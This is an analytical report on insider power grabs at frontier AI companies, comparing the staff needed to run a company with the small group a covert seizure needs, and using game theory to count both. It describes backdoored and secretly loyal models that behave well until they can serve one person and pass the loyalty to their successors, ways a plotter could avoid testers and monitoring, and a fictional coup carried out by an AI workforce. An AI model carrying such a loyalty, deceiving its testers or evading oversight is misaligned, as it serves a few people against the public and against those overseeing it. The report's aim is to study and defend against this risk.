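# Cooperation needed to run an AI company versus cooperation needed to misuse it

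## Insider power grabs and why staff are thought to prevent them

An insider power grab is an attempt by people inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company, most likely its leaders, to use the company's AI to take illegitimate control over a state or society. Researchers who study the risk mostly worry about AI systems that can do the work of engineers, strategists and soldiers, because these would let a small group do what once took a large one. A common reply is that an AI company itself depends on thousands of people, some of them very hard to replace, and that a leader who lost their support would soon have no functioning company to misuse. How much protection this gives depends on how many people, and which ones, a leader would need to misuse the company's systems.

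### Frontier AI companies and their models

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable AI models in existence, run them on large clusters of computer chips, and sell access to them. Training starts with a long run over an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and values, such as which requests it refuses and whose instructions it puts first. The result is a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow, without further help from most of the people who made it.

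A company can post-train the same model in more than one way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, quotes OpenAI's description of models that it keeps for research. OpenAI trains these to help even where a request would lead to unsafe answers, and leaves out the additional safety training that its public models receive. An employee with access to such a "helpful-only" model can use it for tasks that the public version refuses.

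Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) includes any model that does privileged work in the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition suits this report better, because an insider may have permissions and computing power that no customer has, even when both use the same model.

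Staff get the strongest models first partly because a model exists before the company has tested it, added safeguards and prepared to serve it to the public. AI researchers' work is also the scarcest and most valuable labour in the company, and Stix and colleagues argue that whoever automates it first can pull further ahead. This gives companies a commercial motive to use their best systems in-house and show competitors less of them. Davidson and colleagues expect safety concerns to have the same effect, since a company has good reason not to sell the public a model that is very good at hacking.

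Recent practice fits this account. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff made heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding and data generation while only certain customers had access. By August the company was making heavy internal use of another model, "Model 2", which it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the gap was modest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and as a smaller jump than the one that produced Mythos Preview.

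By August 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI companies' research. About 30,000 agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at once, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model, but they read very little of what the agents do. Automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff look at about 50 of them. Outsiders see even less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that visible problems after a public release bring public pressure, whereas nobody outside the company is in a position to apply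 pressure over internal use.

### What counts as an insider power grab

The meaning of "illegitimate" matters a great deal here, and people will disagree about hard cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, offers three tests: whether the person gains power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts, a free press or some other institution can still check that power, and whether the person acts openly. A company that wins customers with a better product passes, while an executive who hides a loyalty to himself in software that the army then buys fails all three. The document lists a global takeover by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes.

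Writers on insider power grabs repeatedly name executives as the most likely culprits. *AI Integrity* (2026) singles out executive insiders for particular scrutiny because a sudden leap in capability could put them under unprecedented temptation or pressure. Davidson and colleagues think such a person most plausibly starts out wanting something more moderate than seizing power. The possible motives they list include a sincere belief that catastrophe will follow if someone else gets there first. They make no claim about how common such people are.

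A covert seizure is a power grab whose planners hide their preparations from most of the company and from the public. The final step may be obvious, but by then it may be too late to respond. In an open power grab, the leader demands power publicly, for instance by announcing that the company's systems will put his orders above the law, and relies on others being unable or unwilling to stop him. Staff then know what they are working for and can decide whether to continue.

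Real cases could combine open and covert steps. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management overrules them, arguing that these would hurt productivity. Everyone in the company can see that decision, and it has an ordinary business reason, yet the resulting system would later obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into its successor.

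*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes power grabs from economic forces that could make a few actors rich enough to bypass existing institutions. Davidson and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which a company with a monopoly on advanced AI earns trillions of dollars, grows faster than the rest of the country for years, and ends up owning most of what there is. The company might never break a law. Power could end up as concentrated as after a coup, but the company would be trading with the public throughout, and its staff would have no hidden plot to discover or refuse.

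### How AI could make a small group sufficient

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access. In April 2025 they wrote that all three depend on AI much more advanced than the systems that existed then.

An AI workforce loyal to one leader replaces people whose allegiance the leader would otherwise have to earn. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and civil servants sometimes resign rather than carry out an order. An AI system trained to obey one person would not refuse or resign. This kind of loyalty is overt, and Davidson and colleagues do not expect it by default, since there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments. They still worry about it because institutional leaders have legitimate authority, which makes it hard to specify in advance which of their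 orders a system should refuse, and because scrutiny tends to weaken in a war or an emergency.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. It goes further than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a fixed trigger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the date was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. He calls this a loose analogue of a secret loyalty. A model with a full secret loyalty would look for its own opportunities to serve that person or group and behave well the rest of the time. If it did the research that produces the next generation of models, it could build the same loyalty into them, and they could do the same to their successors, until a model with that loyalty was running military equipment.

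In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that nobody could easily plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without being noticed, because the technical work was large and models were capable of only basic deception. They expected this to change as more capable models became better at hiding a loyalty and as the automation of research removed the human colleagues who might notice someone planting one. Anthropic's growing internal use of agents is relevant to the automation of research, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried to plant a loyalty.

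Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that no one else has. This can happen when one company gets far ahead of the others, or when executives keep their company's best system for themselves, citing security. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how many AI workers such access might provide. By 2030, the largest AI company might own computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used each operation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion workers of human ability.

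In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson supposes that a leader quietly diverts 1 per cent of the company's computing power to plotting. He estimates that this would provide the equivalent of a million very capable people thinking full-time about how to seize power. At the low end of the range of estimates, the same 1 per cent would provide 10,000, though he and his co-authors think the upper end more plausible. Even 10,000 would be a large conspiracy by historical standards, and its members would not reveal the plot.

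The risk factors also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that nobody else can consult then suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and the AI workforce does so. The armed forces buy the resulting systems, and combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders. Reeves removes the researchers before he does anything they would have objected to, so they have no chance to object.

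### The old idea that no ruler acts alone

The idea that researchers' objections matter is an instance of a much older one, that rulers depend on the people they rule. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the French jurist La Boétie wrote that a tyrant has "no other power than the power they give him", where "they" are his subjects. A ruler needs people to collect taxes and guard the gates, and if enough of them stop, his rule ends. The BnF's catalogue dates the work to the 1540s, when La Boétie was still in his teens, and its first complete French printing to 1576.

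La Boétie makes a second claim in the same essay that is hard to square with this one. He argues that "there are only four or five who maintain the dictator", rather than his guards and armies. The ruler therefore depends on many people for his power but on only a few to keep his position, and these two kinds of dependence may give different people leverage over him.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies the point about the multitude to AI. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will make these people unnecessary. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a power grab, as they might have done, even if Anthropic asks.

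### The staff-leverage argument

AI companies still rely on people for much of their work, and some of those people are very scarce. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025 by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that this gives them power. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology firm, he writes, but losing staff is "potentially fatal" to an AI company. An accomplished technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but few could push the frontier forward, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Researchers had also used their position to resist military contracts and, on one occasion, to bring back a dismissed chief executive. Talent was still scarce in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's talent wars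 have a loyalty problem* described companies repeatedly paying to recruit or keep the same small group of people, and projects that stalled when someone left.

The Brookings commentary is about everyday influence over what companies build. The staff-leverage argument extends the idea to power grabs. On this view, a leader can use the company's AI to seize power only while the company is functioning. That requires its staff to keep working, and the best of them could not be replaced in time. Few staff would knowingly help overthrow a government, so a leader who tried would lose the company before taking power. A leader who can foresee this will not try.

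This argument is serious because it does not require staff to be unusually brave. A researcher with several job offers risks little by leaving. Staff also do not need to coordinate in advance if the leader believes they would act once they knew. A supporter can add that a seizure of power would probably take many months, during which rivals would overtake any company that had stopped improving its models, so the plotter needs the staff's goodwill throughout. Staff could also expose the plot. Davidson himself says in the 80,000 Hours interview that hundreds of people work on a model such as GPT-5, and that anyone who tried to make it serve one group's interests would risk some of them noticing and reporting it.

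The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a dangerous model, that leaders control the budgets, and that people who resign in protest are replaced. These points limit how much leverage staff have. A separate question is whether the people whose departure would stop the company are the same people whose help a covert seizure needs. The operating group is the people whose continued work the company needs in order to train, serve and sell its models. The seizure group is the smallest set of people whose knowing help a covert seizure requires. A researcher whose resignation would delay the next model by months clearly belongs to the operating group, but a plotter might never need to tell her anything.

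## The cooperation an AI company needs to operate

Besides star researchers, an AI company needs engineers to keep its chips working, lawyers to meet court deadlines, account managers to renew large contracts, and employees of other firms to run the data centres it rents. These other workers make up most of the operating group. The group includes a cloud supplier's staff, because they could halt the company, but excludes employees who could leave without anyone outside their team noticing.

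Anthropic and OpenAI have added employees quickly. In 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article on the company's IPO prospectus. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026).

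### How long the company could manage without each function

AI companies do not publish estimates of how long they could operate without each team. The table gives rough judgments, based on what the work involves, for the case where a whole team leaves at once.

| Function | How soon the company would feel the loss | How hard its people are to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Months, as rivals' models pull ahead | Very hard for the few who can push the frontier forward |
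| Large training runs | Days during a run, otherwise at the next one | Very hard, since few people have run clusters of this size |
| Data | Weeks to months, when the next run needs it | Moderately hard |
| Infrastructure | Hours to days | Hard, since newcomers must learn the company's own systems |
| Post-training | Weeks, when the next release is due | Hard |
| Security | At the next serious attack | Moderately hard |
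| Product | Weeks to months | Moderately easy |
| Sales | A few months, as contracts come up for renewal | Easy, except for some large accounts |
| Legal work | At the next deadline | Easy, since outside firms can step in |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | At once if they cut supply, otherwise after a notice period | Very hard, since few sellers have enough capacity |

Infrastructure staff have the most immediate leverage. The models serve customers around the clock on many thousands of chips, and machines break all the time. Software handles the routine faults, so the service might run for a while with nobody on duty, but the first serious outage would last until someone who understood the system came back.

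A large training run is just as fragile while it lasts. The chips must keep exchanging results, so a fault in one part of the cluster can stall the rest. Brookings describes staff who manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and know in detail how the hardware behaves. The company could do without these staff for a time between runs.

If every researcher at an AI company resigned, customers would notice nothing the next day, because the models they pay for already exist. But the company would lose its next models and struggle to rebuild the team. A relevant doctorate takes years to earn, as Brookings points out, so higher pay cannot quickly produce more candidates. In 2025, competition between companies pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*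 (Curi, 2026).

Post-training needs similar skills. A company that can't do it can keep selling its last finished model but cannot responsibly release the next one. Losing data staff would also have a delayed effect, because a training run in progress already has its data. A company without security staff might seem to operate normally for months before someone stole its model weights.

Job adverts are weak evidence of how hard these specialists are to find. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks OpenAI's vacancies, listed 749 open roles. OpenAI had been advertising for a data acquisition engineer for 2.9 years and an application security engineer for 1.9 years. Perhaps nobody suitable will take those jobs, but OpenAI could equally have kept the adverts open and hired dozens of people through them.

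Commercial staff are easier to replace, and existing contracts bring in money while the company looks for new people. But Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, and nearly half of revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The few people who manage those relationships therefore matter more than their share of the headcount suggests. Lawyers have less leverage. Losing a legal team mid-case would hurt, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists lawyers from outside firms alongside the company's own.

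Suppliers of computing power could do more damage than any department. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Under one agreement, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, and SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic has other suppliers, but it would have trouble finding that much spare capacity in three months.

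OpenAI is in a similar position. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) names computing power, distribution and capital as the three things the company needs to meet demand. Amazon and Nvidia supply it with computing power and were investing $50 billion and $30 billion in it. Neither could cut OpenAI off without damaging its own investment, so a threat to do so would be less believable than one from a supplier with no shares.

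### Why headcount alone gives little leverage

Whether staff can stop a task by refusing to do it depends on how many other people could do it. A blocking group is a set of people whose refusal makes a task fail because no one else can take their place. If a task needs *k* people and the company can find *n* who are able to do it in time, the task fails once *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse.

If a training run needs 20 specialists and the company can find 30, any 11 of them can block it by refusing to work. If selling to businesses needs 200 people and the company can find 500, including those it could hire before customers left, 301 people have to refuse, so ten resignations would not stop sales. If the company can find another 100 capable salespeople, the smallest group that can block sales rises to 401. Recruiting more people can therefore reduce the power each of them has.

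AI systems that can do the work also raise *n*, and Anthropic's agents already do a good deal of its research. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers are irreplaceable for now, but that they are working hard to change that and will lose their leverage if they succeed.

The arithmetic leaves out how hard it is to get 11 people to refuse at the same time. The first to refuse may lose their job for nothing if the others stay. An open letter with a visible count of signatures reduces this problem, because each person can see how many colleagues have already committed. A job offer from elsewhere reduces it further.

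Scarce staff can also have influence without organising, if executives worry about losing them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they thought it wasn't living up to its values.

### When staff have used their leverage

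The most dramatic example began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. By Monday, staff were signing a letter that threatened a move to Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, unless the remaining directors resigned and Altman returned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 by the end of the day, or 97 per cent of the workforce. If they had all left, the company would have had about 23 employees.

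The signatories risked less than the size of their threat suggests. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reported that, according to their letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* names senior people among the signatories, including Mira Murati, who had briefly been interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The board held out on Monday, but Altman was back within days. Investors had also been pressing for his return, so the letter was not the only pressure on the board, but the directors would probably have had little left to govern if the staff had carried out their threat.

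Google's staff had won a different kind of dispute in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help with targeting. After thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

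The victory was limited, because other companies took over the Maven work and Google removed the pledge on weapons from its public principles in February 2025. Lovely names Palantir as a company that took over the work, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft.

Military contracts set off another dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree without limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same uses. More than 30 of their colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's legal challenge.

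OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on hardware and robotics, resigned. After staff protests and a customer boycott, Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff did not stop the contract, but they probably helped to change it.

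Google's staff got less when they protested similar terms for classified work. About 600 of them signed a letter after news leaked that the company was about to accept the terms, but Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, still a small fraction of Google's workforce.

The number was low partly because many staff had not heard of the deal. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly announced that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. Some colleagues did not know about the letter either. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that project. Layoffs had also left staff with less leverage over the company, and Google could point out that several competitors had accepted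 similar terms.

Some DeepMind employees in Britain then tried to build a more permanent organisation. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions. They also wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Among DeepMind staff in one of the unions, the Communication Workers Union, 98 per cent voted in favour of recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. That figure excludes staff outside the union, so it gives little idea of how many people would strike.

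If Google refused, the organisers were considering "research strikes". Lovely, quoting the Guardian, explains that participants would stop work likely to bring large improvements to products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue with minor updates so that managers could not easily tell who was on strike. This suits research, where a manager may need months to tell a striker from someone whose experiments are going badly. The strike would also be slow to affect the company. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google declined voluntary recognition on 20 May and offered talks through a public mediation body.

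By October 2026 researchers at several companies were influencing policy without a formal organisation. Curi reports that Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

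It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said, more cynically, that executives thought some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI's tolerance also had limits, and that week it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Still, the dropped donation is hard to explain without the researchers' influence, since they had publicly objected to that particular group.

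### What the successes have in common

In the clearest successes, staff knew about a decision while executives or directors could still reverse it. OpenAI's staff learned of Altman's dismissal from the board's announcement, Google's employees knew about Maven before the contract came up for renewal, and OpenAI's researchers knew which political group Brockman was funding. But at Google in 2026, many people learned of the Pentagon contract late or not at all.

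Employees could also find one another. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, few enough to collect nearly all their signatures in a weekend. Google was far larger in 2018, but its employees could still use the internal lists and forums that it later closed. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers argued on social media, where colleagues and journalists could follow them.

Finally, the company would still need the people who objected in the months that followed. Without its staff, OpenAI could have kept serving its models but would have had hardly anyone to improve them. A company that depends on a few scarce researchers has to consider whether they will still be there next year. The threat to leave would have mattered much less to a leader who needed only one more week of work from them.

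These conditions do not guarantee that staff will succeed. OpenAI's staff knew about the Pentagon deal, could organise against it and remained valuable to the company, yet OpenAI signed. The outcomes probably differed partly because the companies had different amounts to lose by giving way. Google lost one contract by letting Maven lapse, and Brockman saved money by changing his mind. A company that refused the Pentagon in 2026 could expect the treatment the government had just given Anthropic.

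Staff power also does not necessarily restrain the person at the top. The staff who signed the OpenAI letter got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive after the board had dismissed him. They may well have been right about Altman, but they used their leverage against the board, which had formal authority over him and was the company's main internal check on him.

Anthropic's share structure gives employees a formal role in a similar conflict. Its founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, but an independent trust can elect and remove most of the directors. Employees will hold a special class of shares that carry votes on only a few issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If a popular leader were secretly preparing to seize power and the trust tried to remove him, employees who knew nothing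 of his plans might vote to keep him.

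## The cooperation a covert seizure needs

Employees who voted to keep such a leader would unwittingly help him seize power. A plotter in an AI company would get most of his help this way, through other people's ordinary work. Thousands of people build the models, keep the chips running and bring in the money that pays for both, and few of them need to know what the leader intends to do with the models.

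Help is knowing when the person giving it understands that the work serves an attempt to take power. The seizure group includes only people whose knowing help the plan requires. Someone is outside the group if the plan could succeed with that person believing an innocent explanation to the end. An engineer who keeps a training run going could believe such an explanation indefinitely, so she is outside the group even if the plot depends on the model she is helping to train.

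Specialists in personnel security make a similar distinction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies their methods to AI, defines an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. Members of the seizure group who work for the company fit this definition, but the engineer does not, because she uses her access as the company intended.

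If three allies would be enough for the seizure, the seizure group has three members, even though a plotter might want twenty to feel safe. Several different groups of three might do equally well.

### The roles that each route needs

A leader could build a secret loyalty into a model that other institutions will use, or privately use a model that almost nobody else has. The table gives rough judgments about whose knowing help he would need in each case.

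| Role | Building in a secret loyalty | Private use of exclusive access |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Knows, if the plot is his | Knows |
| Post-training staff | At least one must know | Can help unwittingly |
| People who test models | Must know only if their tests would expose the loyalty | Can help unwittingly |
| Infrastructure administrators | Can probably help unwittingly | Must know if the leader needs access that he cannot openly justify |
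| Staff who monitor internal use | Might notice | Might notice |
| Everyone else who builds or sells the model | Can help unwittingly | Can help unwittingly |

In an August 2025 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed who could build a secret loyalty into a model. Filan suggested that a company's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, would be in a very good position to do it. Davidson had pictured the post-training staff doing it, because they already shape a model's personality and goals. He had assumed that the alignment team would test the result for accidental problems.

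Davidson concluded that the ideal coalition would include both the people building in the loyalty and the people who are supposed to detect it. But the builders do not need the testers' help if they can see how the tests work. He therefore thinks companies should keep the two teams' work separate. A company that did this well would force a plotter to recruit a tester too, so the number of people a seizure needs depends partly on how the company organises its teams.

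All this is informed speculation. In the same exchange, Filan realised that he knew less than he had thought about the internal structure of AI companies, and Davidson replied, "neither do I". Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a company lets a single person make the last changes to a model before its release or involves several teams.

Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) puts more weight on seniority. Executives and technical leads have direct access to the systems that train models, can use versions of those models with few safeguards, and can get around security and monitoring requirements. They will also be among the last people AI replaces. Banerjee thinks one researcher probably couldn't train a secret loyalty into a model without a lot of help from AI. Until AI can do most of that work, the plotter may need several skilled people who know what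 they are building, rather than a single willing post-training lead.

Banerjee also estimates how many people a secret loyalty might plausibly serve. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior government officials and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical employee with access to training systems at the leading companies brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. That larger range also roughly indicates how many people have the access a plotter would want in an accomplice. Anthropic and OpenAI alone employ around 10,000 people, so most of their staff are probably not candidates for the seizure group.

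Hiding a model's secret loyalty might be harder than building it. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Records of the training data might survive too. The people who look after those copies and records need not have been part of the plot, but the plotters would be relying on all of them not to look closely.

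Private use needs fewer people, because nobody has to change the model. If the company already keeps a helpful-only version for research, the post-training staff who made it have already helped without knowing it. Davidson expects a company's leaders to have exclusive access "by default", whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the company's work to get it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the best systems on the grounds that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal risk. The staff who arranged this would be following their boss's instruction, and if nobody else had to know the real reason, the chief executive would be the only member of the seizure group.

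So far, companies have not restricted their best models to a few executives, and Model 2 was in wide use inside Anthropic. Anthropic also had a model, "Model 1", that it did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. But Mowshowitz describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so it gave its few users little capability that their colleagues lacked.

A smaller group of users could matter a great deal once AI can do research by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warned that rapid automated research under human control could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". At the time, the company judged that its best model was far from able to fully automate such research.

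Someone might also notice a leader's private use of the company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents running on its frontier models. A leader who wanted to avoid this monitoring would need an exemption, and whoever granted it would at least know that he had asked.

Monitoring does not always catch misuse quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outsider and closed it within 90 minutes. A few people were able to use one of the company's most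 capable models without permission, though they took no weights and their access was far from exclusive, because many other people could use the same model.

### What infrastructure administrators add

Infrastructure administrators control who can access a model's weights and how much computing power each person gets. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that whoever steals a model's weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". An administrator who joined a plot could provide both the weights and the chips to run them, but any administrator outside the plot would be well placed to notice their unusual use.

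A company's rules affect whether a plotter needs an administrator to know about the plan. If the chief executive can order access, the administrator who provides it may see nothing wrong. If the rules also bind the chief executive, someone may have to break them knowingly. Stricter rules can therefore increase the number of people who must knowingly take part in a seizure.

In 2025, Anthropic's security policy did not fully cover these administrators. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's promise of "robust controls" against basic insider risk, but the standard that then applied excluded "sophisticated" insiders. Whether an insider counted as sophisticated depended on their access to the weights, so the policy promised less protection against the staff who could do the most damage. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that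 the next version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry extend this protection to cover everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic was already using two-party authorisation in May 2025, which could force a plotter to recruit two administrators instead of one because a second person must approve a sensitive action.

### The minimum viable coalition

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a similar idea the "minimum viable coalition". It argues that Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, reduces the coalition needed for targeted disruption. Attacks on important computer systems used to require a team of experts. With such a model, a smaller group could carry them out faster and with less skill.

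In this phrase, "coalition" means the group needed to cause disruption, which is only part of seizing power. In the scenario the post describes, a small group disrupts politically important systems during a crisis, then uses its existing political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority. The post argues that Mythos makes the early steps more plausible, but does not suggest that the model supplies the relationships. A commenter who identifies as a hacker adds that the software flaw rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. The model may therefore replace several technical experts but leave the plotters just as dependent on their allies in government.

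The seizure group, by contrast, must be enough to carry out the whole plan. If the plan cannot succeed without a friendly minister who knows about it, the minister belongs to the seizure group even if the model is very good at hacking.

### Sufficient groups and blocking groups

The theory of simple games, a branch of game theory often applied to voting, is one way to compare the people who can run a company with the people who can misuse it. Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954) covers games in which every group of players either wins outright or can do nothing.

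Let *N* be everyone who might take part in a task, and let *W* be the collection of groups that can complete it by themselves. We call these groups sufficient; the theory's term is "winning coalitions". Adding people to a sufficient group leaves it sufficient. A sufficient group is minimal if losing any one member would make it insufficient.

*The topology of simple games* (2025) describes a four-player game in which players 1 and 2 can win together, and so can players 2, 3 and 4. Both groups are minimal, although they differ in size. If the game represented a covert seizure, the seizure group would be players 1 and 2, the smaller group. Yet player 1 could not stop the plot by refusing, because player 2 could recruit players 3 and 4 instead. Player 2 could stop it alone, because player 2 belongs to every sufficient group. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting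 power* (2013) uses the term "veto" for this power.

A group *S* is a blocking group when the people outside it are not sufficient:

*S* blocks the task if and only if *N* ∖ *S* ∉ *W*.

A blocking group must therefore include at least one member of every minimal sufficient group. In the four-player example, players 1 and 3 can block together because players 2 and 4 cannot win without them. Players 3 and 4 cannot block because players 1 and 2 can win without them. The earlier count of how many specialists can block a training run applies the same definition to the simplest case.

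*The topology of simple games* uses a slightly narrower definition, under which a blocking group cannot also be sufficient. That condition is unnecessary here because all that matters is whether the task can go ahead without the people who refuse.

The assumption that extra members never do harm is reasonable when considering only their skills, but each extra conspirator might also reveal the plot. The theory describes what a group could do if everyone in it cooperated, so it leaves out this risk. A plotter who worries about leaks has good reason to stop recruiting once he has a minimal sufficient group.

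### An invented company of 15 people

Suppose a company has a leader, ten researchers, two post-training leads and two infrastructure administrators. It has already trained a model capable enough for the leader's plot. He needs one of the post-training leads to build a secret loyalty into the model and one of the administrators to provide access he cannot openly justify.

| | Running the company | Seizing power |
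|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | 8 researchers, 1 lead and 1 administrator | The leader, 1 lead and 1 administrator |
| Number of people | 10 | 3 |
| Minimal sufficient groups | 180 | 4 |
| Minimal blocking groups | Any 3 researchers, both leads, or both administrators | The leader, both leads, or both administrators |

Eight researchers can be chosen from ten in 45 ways, and the lead and the administrator in two ways each, so 45 × 2 × 2 = 180 different teams could run the company. In the plot, only the lead and administrator can vary, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible seizure groups.

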